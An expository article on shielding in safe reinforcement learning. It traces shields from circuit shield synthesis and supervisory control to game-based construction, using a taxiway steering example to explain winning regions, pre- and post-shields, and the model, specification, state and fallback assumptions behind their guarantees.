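# Shielding in safe reinforcement learning, from formal shields to shields that allow for perception error

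## What is a shield, and what does it assume?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that restricts or corrects an agent's actions at runtime so that a stated safety property holds. Engineers usually compute it before training, from a written safety requirement and a model of the agent's surroundings. It then blocks actions that could lead to a violation, both during training and after deployment. The agent learns everything else by trial and error. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs and machines behave as specified. Researchers have tried it in computer games, robotics and autonomous driving.

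### Reinforcement learning and the taxiway example

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from rewards. At each time step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward and information about the new situation. Over many attempts, it searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward in the long run.

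The standard model of this set-up is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

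A small steering problem makes this concrete. An aircraft rolls along a taxiway. Its state is a pair of numbers: a position from 1 to 5 across the pavement, and a heading of −1 (drifting left), 0 (straight) or +1 (drifting right). That gives 15 states. Positions 0 and 6 are off the pavement and count as unsafe. Two things happen at each step, always in the same order:

1. The position changes by the old heading.
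2. The command left, hold or right changes the heading by −1, 0 or +1, and the heading never goes beyond −1 or +1.

Commands always work in the exact version of the problem, but in the failing version a left or right command has no effect with probability 0.1.

The order of the updates matters because the aircraft moves before its heading changes. If an aircraft at position 4 with heading +1, written (4, +1), receives the command left, it moves one more position to the right before straightening out, and ends up at (5, 0).

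The example simplifies a case from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a wheeled robot that stands in for an aircraft and uses a camera to follow a taxiway's centre line. The model divides the robot's distance from the line into five ranges and its angle to the line into three. Each of the three commands succeeds with probability 0.9 and is otherwise replaced by one of the other two. Leaving the pavement and turning too far both count as failures.

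### Why exploration and penalties give no guarantee

Suppose the agent receives a reward for making progress and a penalty for leaving the pavement. At first it doesn't know where the edge is or what happens there. It learns that position 6 is bad by steering into it, perhaps many times. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real taxiway each of those attempts is an accident.

The problem remains even after training is complete. An agent that maximises expected return will risk a penalty if the expected gain outweighs it. Suppose the penalty for an accident is 100 and a shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. The expected penalty is 0.1, so if the shortcut gains a reward of 1, the optimal policy takes it. A larger penalty lowers the shortcut's expected return, but the designer has to guess in advance how large is enough, and the agent learns only an approximation of the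 optimal policy anyway.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, describes a simulated drone that had to deliver a package among buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. An agent trained with a penalty for crashes but no shield settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. This is one toy grid, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can still choose a risky route after it has finished training with a penalty. Similarly, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that, in their own set-up, punishing an agent each time it proposes an unsafe action does not guarantee that such actions disappear from its final policy.

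### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

The overview article sorts the remedies into three families. Reward shaping keeps the ordinary learning process but redesigns the reward so that safe behaviour earns a higher reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost alongside the reward, and the goal is typically to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays below a limit. Shielding blocks unsafe actions just before the agent would take them.

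*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies shielding to automated parking, mentions constraints on the MDP itself and extra terms in the loss function that steer learning away from unsafe behaviour, as in constrained policy optimisation. It adds that shaping and constraints can make exploration safer, as well as the finished policy. But a limit on expected cost applies only to the average, so a policy can respect it and still run off the road in a particular episode. An agent that has to estimate the cost from experience may also exceed the limit while it is learning.

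A shield guarantees that individual actions are safe, but this requires a model, supplied beforehand, of everything that matters for safety. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that come with proofs, these methods do not apply where no such model is available, and only approaches without proof remain. A designer who has a model can combine both kinds of method, for instance by running a shield and also lowering the reward for actions that come close to the safety limit.

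### Two places to put a shield

In its simplest form, a shield is a function that maps each state to a set of allowed actions. In practice, it is often a large lookup table. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the decisions a shield enforces as safe only "within the assumed model". Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield may forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety. Without this requirement, a shield could keep the aircraft safe by allowing it only to hold a straight course down the middle, which would leave nothing to learn.

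A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shields. At (4, +1) in the exact version, where only left is safe, a pre-shield offers the list {left}, while a post-shield allows left and changes hold or right to left. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the pre-shield's method action masking and divides post-shielding into replacement, which substitutes some safe action, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Projection suits actions such as steering angles.

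The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield can be added to a finished agent whose policy no longer changes, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. A post-shield can be turned into a pre-shield by allowing only the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Turning a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for picking the replacement action.

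### Safety properties and dangerous states

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, and no later behaviour can undo it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A requirement that a drone arrive within 30 minutes is also a safety property, because any violation is clear once the time has run out. "The drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has been in the air, it might still arrive. A shield can serve liveness properties only under further assumptions. For example, it could stop the drone from draining its battery on the way and rely on the agent to reach the destination.

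A shield that steps in only when the next move would break the rule may be too late. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. This is why unsafe states, which are themselves violations, are distinguished from dangerous states, where nothing the agent does can guarantee that it will avoid a violation.

On the taxiway, position 6 is unsafe. The state (5, +1) is dangerous because, although the aircraft is still on the pavement, the next step carries it to position 6 under any of the three commands, since the position changes by the old heading. So in (4, +1) the shield must forbid hold and right, even though both leave the aircraft on the pavement for now. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call states like (4, +1), where some actions are acceptable and others are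 not, critical. They reserve "safe" for states where every action is acceptable, such as (3, 0).

The winning region, a term from game theory, is the set of states from which the agent can keep meeting the safety requirement. A shield with an absolute guarantee keeps the agent inside this region, and most of the work of computing the shield is finding the region.

### States and observations

The rules above assume that the aircraft's state, meaning where it is and which way it points, is directly available. A real aircraft uses software, usually a neural network, to estimate its state from a camera image, and the estimate can be wrong. Each state in Scarbro and colleagues' model is therefore a triple of the true state, the observation (the image) and the estimate.

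Usage of the word "observation" varies. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call the image a raw sensor input and use "observation" only for the network's output. They also define a perfect-perception shield, the kind described so far, as a map from each true state to a set of allowed actions. An agent with a camera cannot use such a shield directly because it does not have access to the true state.

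Earlier work did not distinguish between observations and states. In their description of reinforcement learning, Alshiekh and colleagues write that the agent "receives an observation" at each step, and they use the same symbol for the observation and the state.

### Four assumptions

A shield's guarantee is conditional. Four assumptions carry it, and each can fail while the other three hold, or very nearly so.

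The *model assumption* is that the shield's model covers everything the environment can do that matters for safety. The model may be coarse. It can leave out temperature, paint and the agent's goal, and it can include behaviour that never occurs, but it must not omit safety-relevant behaviour that does occur. Suppose engineers compute a shield from the exact version of the taxiway, but the real aircraft follows the failing version. At (4, +1) the shield permits only left. One time in ten the command has no effect, the aircraft moves to (5, +1), and a step later it is on the grass. The shield worked as designed, but its model left out the failed command. Alshiekh and colleagues build the assumption into their construction by counting any departure of the environment from the model as a win for the shield, because the shield has to work correctly only in environments that conform to the model.

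The *specification assumption* is that the written safety property captures the harm people want to avoid. The taxiway property refers only to positions 0 and 6. If a light mast stands close to the pavement, an aircraft at position 5 may clip it with a wing tip. The model predicts the aircraft's movements correctly and the wheels never leave the pavement, so the property holds throughout the collision. More computation would not have revealed the gap, because the property is an input to the computation.

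The *state assumption* is that the shield receives the true current state, or at least its safety-relevant part. Suppose an aircraft is at (4, +1) but its camera system reports (3, +1). Every command is acceptable in the reported state, so the shield lets the agent hold. The aircraft then moves to (5, +1), where no command can save it, even though the model and the property are both correct. According to the overview article, a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues list three assumptions, namely that an MDP can describe the environment, that someone has constructed an abstraction of it, and that the learner can take in the shield's internal state along with the environment's. Their shield reads a label of the current state, but they do not list the assumption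 that this label is correct.

Finally, the *fallback assumption* is that some acceptable action is always available when the shield intervenes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the construction guarantees this as long as the agent starts inside the winning region and the environment conforms to the model. But if a pilot hands over control at (5, +1), no command is acceptable and the agent is in a stuck state, where the shield allows no action. The overview article suggests a predefined emergency action for such cases, such as braking or landing. Rieder and colleagues let the shield permit the least risky action, which is sensible in general but doesn't help at (5, +1), where all three commands are equally bad. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another sensor reading, halting, or alerting a human operator, but leave the choice outside their study. Stuck states also appear when the safety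 requirement is too strict for the environment. In the failing version, every command carries some risk even at (4, +1), so a shield that requires zero risk allows none of them. The practical solution is to tolerate a small risk.

Every later design keeps some of these assumptions and relaxes others, usually by replacing them with weaker ones. Scarbro and Mangal's shield, for instance, still requires an exact model of how the system moves, but it does not need the true state. Instead, it requires labelled examples for estimating how often the perception system errs, and its guarantee depends on the true error rates lying within the estimated ranges.

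## How did shields arise in formal methods?

The first shields protected digital circuits. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small component to a circuit. The component reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and overwrites any output that would break a critical rule. The proposal drew on older work in logic, control theory and computer security, and resembles a backup arrangement that control engineers already used. Methods from these traditions differ in what they are allowed to change and what information they need.

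### Constructing a device from its specification

Church's problem, which Thomas dates to 1957 in a tutorial on its solution, is to find an algorithm that turns a specification into a device that satisfies it. The device reads an endless sequence of bits and, as Walukiewicz explains in *Synthesis with finite automata*, must output one bit for each before the next arrives.

This last condition makes the problem hard. An example is the specification "the output contains finitely many 1s exactly when the input contains infinitely many". Every complete input sequence has a correct output, either all 0s or all 1s, but no device can always produce a correct output bit by bit as the input arrives. An opponent can send 0s until the device outputs a 1, as it eventually must, then send a single 1 and go back to 0s. Repeating this gives infinitely many 1s in both the input and the output, which violates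 the specification.

Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game in which one player picks the input bits and the other picks the output bits. A device exists exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. They also showed that whenever any device works, one with finitely many internal states does too.

Computer scientists call this kind of construction reactive synthesis. It builds the device from scratch, so it enforces the whole specification and may choose every output. Engineers therefore have to write down everything they want. Walukiewicz warns that a loose specification is likely to give "strange" solutions. For example, a traffic light that shows red in all directions forever satisfies the rule that two crossing roads must never both have green.

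### Supervisors that switch events off

Supervisory control starts from an existing system, such as a factory or a communication network, which control theorists call the plant. The plant produces events such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can switch off, and uncontrollable ones, such as breakdowns. The supervisor reads the sequence of events so far and returns the set of events allowed to happen next, but it cannot force an event to happen.

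Let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce and K the set that the engineers want to permit, with every beginning of a permitted sequence also in K. If Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, K is controllable when

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

In words, no uncontrollable event can take the plant from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. If K fails this test, the supervisor has to forbid more. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable subset of the permitted set. A unique largest subset always exists because the union of controllable sets is controllable. There is therefore a supervisor that restricts the plant as little as possible.

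In the taxiway example, commands are controllable events and command failures are uncontrollable events. In the exact version, a supervisor disables hold and right at (4, +1). In the failing version, the supervisor can never let an aircraft that starts out straight turn, because every later attempt to straighten out could fail. The largest controllable behaviour is therefore to hold a straight course forever.

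A supervisor is similar to a pre-shield, and both need a model of the plant. Ramadge and Wonham point out that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem circuit designers also face. Their survey also covers partial observation, where the supervisor doesn't observe every event, so control theorists were working on hidden information decades before anyone built a shield for a system that uses a camera.

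### Halting a program or switching controllers

Runtime enforcement, which developed in computer security, requires less knowledge of the system. A monitor watches a running program and intervenes when the program is about to break a policy. Bloem and colleagues describe three versions. Schneider's monitor halts the program. Ligatti and colleagues use edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions. Falcone and colleagues hold actions in a buffer and release them once the execution is known to be safe. All three require the policy and an accurate record of the program's actions, but not a model of its internal workings.

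None of these remedies suits a circuit that must respond at every clock tick. A traffic light, for example, must keep showing a colour and can't wait for a monitor to see what happens next. A shield for such a system therefore cannot halt, or add or remove time steps. It has to replace a wrong output in the same step, without seeing later inputs and outputs.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a physical machine two controllers. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, trusted one serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can keep it safe. To do this, the module needs a description of that region and a reading of the machine's physical state, which usually comes from sensors. At (4, +1), if the complex controller commands hold, Simplex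 would hand the steering to the backup, whereas a post-shield would correct only that one command.

### Why a shield is easier to build than a verified circuit

Model checking, the standard way to verify a circuit, determines whether any possible behaviour of the design breaks a property. This may take too much time or memory for a large design, and the source code may be missing for a component bought from another company. Reactive synthesis doesn't need an existing design, but it does need a complete specification, and Bloem and colleagues note that writing one can be as hard as implementing the design.

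Their way out is to enforce only a handful of critical properties and to ignore how the design works. Their running example is a controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. It may contain car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but the shield has to enforce just three rules:

1. The two roads never both have green.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both lights are red.
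3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

An automaton with three ordinary states and one error state captures all three. The shield must work with any controller, so the controller's size doesn't affect the time needed to compute the shield. But the bound that Bloem and colleagues prove on this time grows exponentially with the number of states in the property automaton, so the method is fast only when the critical properties are few and simple.

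The shield must meet two requirements, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the controller and shield together always satisfy the properties. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when necessary and, here, also as little as possible. This second requirement rules out the permanently red traffic light. It also allows the specification to be incomplete, because the original controller still supplies the behaviour that the specification leaves out.

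The shield needs no memory to enforce the first two rules. Let p be 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, h be 1 when the highway has green, and f be 1 when the farm road has green. The corrected lights are h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. If both roads have green and no emergency vehicle is approaching, the highway stays green and the farm road turns red.

### Limiting the damage from an error

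The third rule is harder because the best correction depends on what the controller does next. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal paper that builds on the 2015 work, shows this with a short trace. The trace leaves out emergency vehicles. Each pair of letters stands for the two lights, so "gr" means green for the first road and red for the second. Bold marks the outputs that a shield changed.

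| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | **rg** | **rr** | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | **rr** | gr | gr | rr |

The controller makes one mistake, at step 2. Shield A replaces the faulty output with green for the second road. The controller then gives green to the first road, which would have been fine on its own, but shield A has to insert a red phase first and so overrides the controller again. Shield B replaces the faulty output with red for both roads. Either road may have green after that, so shield B can pass on the controller's next output unchanged.

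A *k-stabilizing shield* limits such after-effects by differing from the design for at most k consecutive steps after an error, counting the step of the error. Shield B needs one step here and shield A needs two. In the 2015 version, a second error during the recovery sends the shield into a fail-safe mode, where it keeps enforcing the properties but no longer limits how much it deviates from the design. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that errors are rare.

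To recover well, the shield must track which states the design might be in. After the faulty "gg" at step 2, the correct output could have been rr, gr or rg, so the shield follows all three possibilities. The next output, gr, cannot directly follow rg, which rules out that possibility. The shield applies a rule that Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty", counting a new error only when an output is inconsistent with every remaining possibility.

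As on the taxiway, the shield has to act before a violation occurs, so an output counts as an error as soon as it leaves the winning region.

### The circuits tested

For the three traffic rules, Bloem and colleagues' tool produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After simplification, the shield had 5 latches, each storing one bit, and 41 two-input logic gates. They planted two bugs in a textbook traffic controller and attached the shield to it. One bug let green switch directly from the farm road to the highway in a rare situation, and the other turned only the highway red for an emergency vehicle. In the trace they report, each bug occurred once and the shield corrected it in one step.

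A second test used an arbiter for the ARM AMBA bus, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. The rule was that no new access may start until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. This shield had 4 latches and 77 gates and also took a fraction of a second to compute. A planted bug made the arbiter count one transfer too early and start the next burst too soon, and the shield blocked the start. But the arbiter's internal counter ran as if the burst had begun, so nothing else could start until that burst would have ended, a delay the rule did not cover.

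The third set consisted of ten common specification patterns, with a deadline added wherever a pattern required only that something happen eventually. Most shields took well under a second to compute. But for one pattern, lengthening the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the computing time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the shield's size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

These results show that small rule sets produce small shields. They are weaker evidence of how well shields handle bugs in real products, because the tests on running designs used errors that the researchers had planted.

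### Admissible shields

For some properties, no k-stabilizing shield exists, however large k is. Suppose a design must choose mode A or mode B at the first step and keep it forever, but its first output is invalid. The shield has to pick a mode. If it picks A and the design continues in B, the shield must override every later output, even though the design made only one mistake.

Admissible shields, which Könighofer and colleagues first proposed in a 2016 conference paper, are built for such cases. When recovery within a fixed number of steps is possible, an admissible shield guarantees the fastest one. Otherwise, it chooses a correction that allows the fastest recovery if the design's later outputs are favorable. The shield guarantees safety in both cases, but in the second, whether it returns control within k steps depends on the design's behavior.

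A stress test shows the difference on the bus arbiter with growing sets of rules. The table gives results for shields with a fail-safe mode.

| Rules enforced | States in the automaton | k-stabilizing shield, Bloem and colleagues | Admissible shield, Könighofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | k = 1, 0.1 s | same result |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | k = 2, 65 s | same result |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | k = 2, 242 s | same result |
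| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | none after an hour | 1 step at best, 45 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | none after an hour | 2 steps at best, 98 s |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | none after an hour | 2 steps at best, 432 s |

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues attributed the three failures to the number of states and signals. The later paper reports that no k-stabilizing shield exists for these rule sets, so more computing time would not have helped.

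Könighofer and colleagues also made the fail-safe mode optional, so that a shield can keep recovering no matter how often the design makes errors. This sometimes requires a much larger shield. For the troublesome pattern above, with a deadline of 12 steps, the size rose from 2,901 gates to 49,840.

They also extend the construction so that the shield preserves liveness properties that the design satisfies. Otherwise, enforcing a safety rule could break these properties. Suppose the rule allows an arbiter to grant only one resource at a time, but the arbiter answers every request by granting two. A shield that always keeps the second grant obeys the rule, but nobody ever receives the first resource, which the arbiter alone would have granted repeatedly.

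### Signals that the shield can read exactly

All of this relies on the shield having an exact reading of the design's inputs and outputs. In a circuit it does, because these are bits, and the shield reads the same bits that the design reads and writes. The shield therefore has to correct errors in the design's outputs, but never errors in its own reading of them. After a faulty output, any uncertainty is about what the design should have done, since the output the shield sent in its place is known exactly.

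The 2017 paper already includes an example outside this setting, in which a human operator sends a simulated drone from waypoint to waypoint while a pre-shield removes the unsafe choices. The shield's specification has no input signals for the rules about adjacent waypoints, poor radio coverage, restricted zones and an adversary's path. Each state of the waypoint automaton stands for a place on the map, and the automaton changes state when the operator sends a command. The shield is built on the assumption that the drone goes where the operator sends it.

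The same bookkeeping works in the exact version of the taxiway, where a known starting state and the list of commands determine every later state. In the failing version, one failed command can make the shield's record wrong. If the aircraft is at (3, +1) and the command left has no effect, the shield records (4, 0), where hold is safe, but the aircraft is at (4, +1), where hold is unsafe. To detect the error, the shield needs a measurement of the aircraft's real position and heading, and that measurement can be wrong too. When Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2017, they still assumed that the shield reads the state exactly, and studied how to compute a shield for an agent that is still learning.

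## How is a shield with an absolute guarantee computed?

A circuit's shield could work from its rules alone, because the rules concerned outputs that the shield sets itself. For a learning agent, a rule such as "Stay on the pavement" concerns the aircraft's position, which depends on earlier commands, so the shield also needs a model of how the surroundings respond. Alshiekh and colleagues (AAAI 2018) turn the rule into one automaton and the model into another, combine the two into a game between the agent and the environment, and solve the game before training begins.

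### From a written rule to an automaton

The rule comes as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Xp means that p holds at the next step, Gp that p holds at every step from now on, and Fp that p holds at some step. The formula p U q means that p holds until q does, and that q does hold eventually. On the taxiway the rule is

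G(1 ≤ position ≤ 5).

The running example in the 2017 paper is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. One half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

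In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The other half is the same with "open" and "close" swapped.

The construction handles only safety properties, not liveness properties such as F(arrived). A *bad prefix* is a finite beginning of a run that already settles a violation. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) uses a test based only on the formula's written form. The test first moves every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic statement. If the result contains no U (and no F, which is shorthand for a formula with U), the formula expresses a safety property.

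Because bad prefixes are finite, an automaton with finitely many states can recognise them. A *safety automaton* reads the run one step at a time, changing state as it does. Some of its states are safe, and a run satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves them. The taxiway automaton has one safe state and one error state, which it enters when the position becomes 0 or 6. The valve rule needs more states, because they have to record the current setting and how recently it changed. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

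### A deliberately coarse model

The second automaton describes the environment. It reads pairs of an action and a *label*, which is the information the shield receives about the current state. An *observer function* f: S → L assigns a label to every true state. The automaton is an *abstraction* of the environment if no possible run of the real environment takes it out of its safe states. If it does leave them, the environment has behaved in a way the model excludes.

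This is the model assumption in exact form. Because the model may include extra behaviour, it can be far simpler than the real system, and it can be finite even when the real system has infinitely many states. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, write the tank in this way with whole-number levels from 0 to 100. The agent chooses to open or close the valve. The environment then chooses an inflow of 1 or 2 if the valve is open (0 if it is closed) and an outflow of 0 or 1, and the new level is

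s′ = max(0, min(100, s + inflow − outflow)).

When the valve in the simulated tank is open, each of the four combinations of inflow and outflow has probability 1/4. The game leaves out these probabilities, so the environment may choose the largest inflow and no outflow every time.

### Solving the safety game

The states of the game are pairs (q, m), where q is a state of the rule's automaton and m is a state of the model's. In each round the environment presents a label, the agent chooses an action, and both automata move. If F and F_M are the safe states of the two automata, and Q and Q_M are all their states, the safe states of the game are

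(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M)).

The agent is therefore safe as long as the rule holds or once the environment has departed from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states where the environment has departed from the model into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins, and all failures into a single error state. The tank game then has 602 states.

The next task is to find the dangerous states, by working backwards from the unsafe ones. Let δ(s, a, e) be the state that follows s when the agent chooses a and the environment responds with e. Then

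D₀ = the set of unsafe states,

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a there is a response e with δ(s, a, e) ∈ Dᵢ}.

In words, each round adds the states where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond by moving into the set built so far. The computation stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen because there are finitely many states. The result is called a fixpoint, and all states outside it form the winning region W. Zhu and colleagues compute the same region by starting with every state that does not already break the rule and repeatedly deleting those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the current set.

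The formula assumes that the agent moves first, like a pilot who steers before knowing whether the steering will work. When the environment moves first, as it does with its label in the 2017 game, "there is a response" comes before "for every action", so a state is dangerous if the environment has a move that leaves the agent without a good reply.

Grädel's lecture slides *model checking games* give a short algorithm that saves time by not checking every state in every round. For each position, it stores a list of predecessors and a count of the moves still open there. When a position is found to be lost for the agent, the algorithm visits its predecessors. If the environment moves at a predecessor, that predecessor is lost too. If the agent moves there, the predecessor's count goes down by one, and the predecessor is lost when its count reaches zero. The algorithm handles each possible move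 only once, which agrees with the running time of O(|V| + |E|) that *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives for safety games with |V| positions and |E| moves.

In the positions that remain, which form the winning region, the environment has no move that leads out, and the agent always has at least one move that stays inside. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states this property for games on graphs in general. An agent that starts in the winning region can therefore stay there forever by looking only one step ahead, because the backward computation has already accounted for all later steps.

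### Linear time on a very large game

A running time linear in the size of the game helps only if the game is small. But the sizes of the two automata multiply, and the number of possible moves grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Zhu and colleagues therefore also solve the game symbolically. They store each set of states as a Boolean formula in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, and compute the fixpoint on the formulas. This gives up the linear bound but avoids listing the states. In their tests, the explicit method did well on small formulas, and the symbolic method was best overall.

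Alshiekh and colleagues used small models and computed their shields on a desktop computer in 2 seconds for a robot in a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, 2 seconds for a simulated car, and less than a second for the tank. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, warn that large environments require long computations and huge tables, because the shield needs an entry for every action in every reachable state. One alternative they describe analyses only the next few steps while the agent is running, but the analysis can take any amount of time, so it suits agents that can safely wait. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard learning software, but they write that it is still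 restricted to small state spaces because it relies on explicit lists of states.

### Reading off the allowed actions

Once W is known, the pre-shield follows directly. In game state g, after label l, it allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ is now the transition function of the 2017 game. The post-shield uses the same set and replaces any action outside it with a fixed member. The solution of a game is usually a strategy with a single winning move for each situation. A shield keeps all the winning moves and leaves the choice between them to the agent.

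In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and raise the level from 93 to 99, just under the limit. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Both thresholds follow from combining the level limits with the valve's three-second delay, though neither appears in the rule.

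### The taxiway with reliable and unreliable steering

In the exact version of the taxiway, the environment has no choices, so a state is dangerous when every command leads to an unsafe state. The first round finds (5, +1) and its mirror image (1, −1). The second round checks for states from which all three commands lead to one of these two. The candidates on the left are (2, −1) and (1, 0). At (2, −1), left and hold lead to (1, −1), but right leads to (1, 0), which is safe. At (1, 0), only left leads to (1, −1). The same holds by symmetry on the right, so the second round adds no dangerous states, and the computation ends with 13 of the 15 states in the winning region.

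The resulting shield blocks only six of the 39 combinations of a winning state and a command. It allows only right at (2, −1) and only left at (4, +1). It forbids left at (1, 0) and right at (5, 0). In the other nine winning states, it allows every command.

Now suppose that an adversary may cancel any left or right command, leaving the heading unchanged. This is the worst-case model of the failing version, in which a steering command has no effect one time in ten. The shield must assume that steering can fail at any step, and even at every step.

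| Round | New dangerous states, exact version | New dangerous states, adversary may cancel commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1), (5, +1) | (1, −1), (5, +1) |
| 2 | none | (2, −1), (4, +1) |
| 3 | – | (3, −1), (3, +1) |
| 4 | – | (4, −1), (2, +1) |
| 5 | – | (5, −1), (1, +1) |
| 6 | – | none |

At (2, −1) the command right no longer helps, because the adversary can cancel it and send the aircraft to (1, −1). This makes (2, −1) dangerous, which makes (3, −1) dangerous, and so on across the pavement. All ten states with a non-zero heading are therefore in the dangerous set. Only the five straight states remain, and the shield allows only the command hold in them, the same restriction that supervisory control imposes on the failing version. An aircraft that starts at (4, 0) stays at position 4 and can never return to the centre line.

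The guarantee is sound, but it leaves the agent no freedom, and the dangers it rules out vary greatly in likelihood. In the failing version, an aircraft at (1, +1) that keeps trying to straighten out leaves the pavement only if four commands fail in a row, a 1 in 10,000 chance. At (5, +1) it is certain to leave the pavement. The game puts both states in the same set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a method that ignores the difference between likely and unlikely events "may be overly conservative". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a later design that keeps the probabilities and blocks an action only if it adds too much risk.

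Engineers can also keep the absolute guarantee and weaken the adversary, for example by assuming that the steering never fails at two consecutive steps. The model then needs one extra bit to record whether the last command failed, which doubles the number of states to 30. An aircraft at (3, +1) can now command left and, if this fails, command left again at (4, +1), where the command must work. Turning is possible again in the middle of the pavement, although (4, +1) is still dangerous for an aircraft whose last command did not fail. But the guarantee now holds only if the steering never fails twice in a row, which is not true of the failing version, where two failures in a row have a probability of 1 in 100.

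Worst-case reasoning restricts the agent much less when it has room to escape. Pranger and Könighofer tested this kind of reasoning in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without being caught. The opponent follows a fixed patrol route, but the shield allows for any move the opponent could make. Over five training runs, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught. The shield ruled out every risk of capture and still left a way to the goal, which the taxiway shield cannot do once steering may fail.

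### The guarantee and its conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. The proofs rely on the following conditions:

1. The model is an abstraction of the real environment under the observer function f.
2. The game starts in the winning region.
3. At each step, the shield receives the label f(s) of the true current state s.
4. The agent's actions reach the environment only if the shield allows them.

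The first property is *correctness*. For every run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that the agent and the environment can produce, the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), … satisfies the rule, and the shield always allows at least one action. The proof follows the two automata along the run. Each allowed action leads to another winning state, and each winning state has a winning action for every label that may come next, so the shield always has an action to allow. The rule's automaton could reach its error state only after the model's automaton had reached its own, which the first condition rules out.

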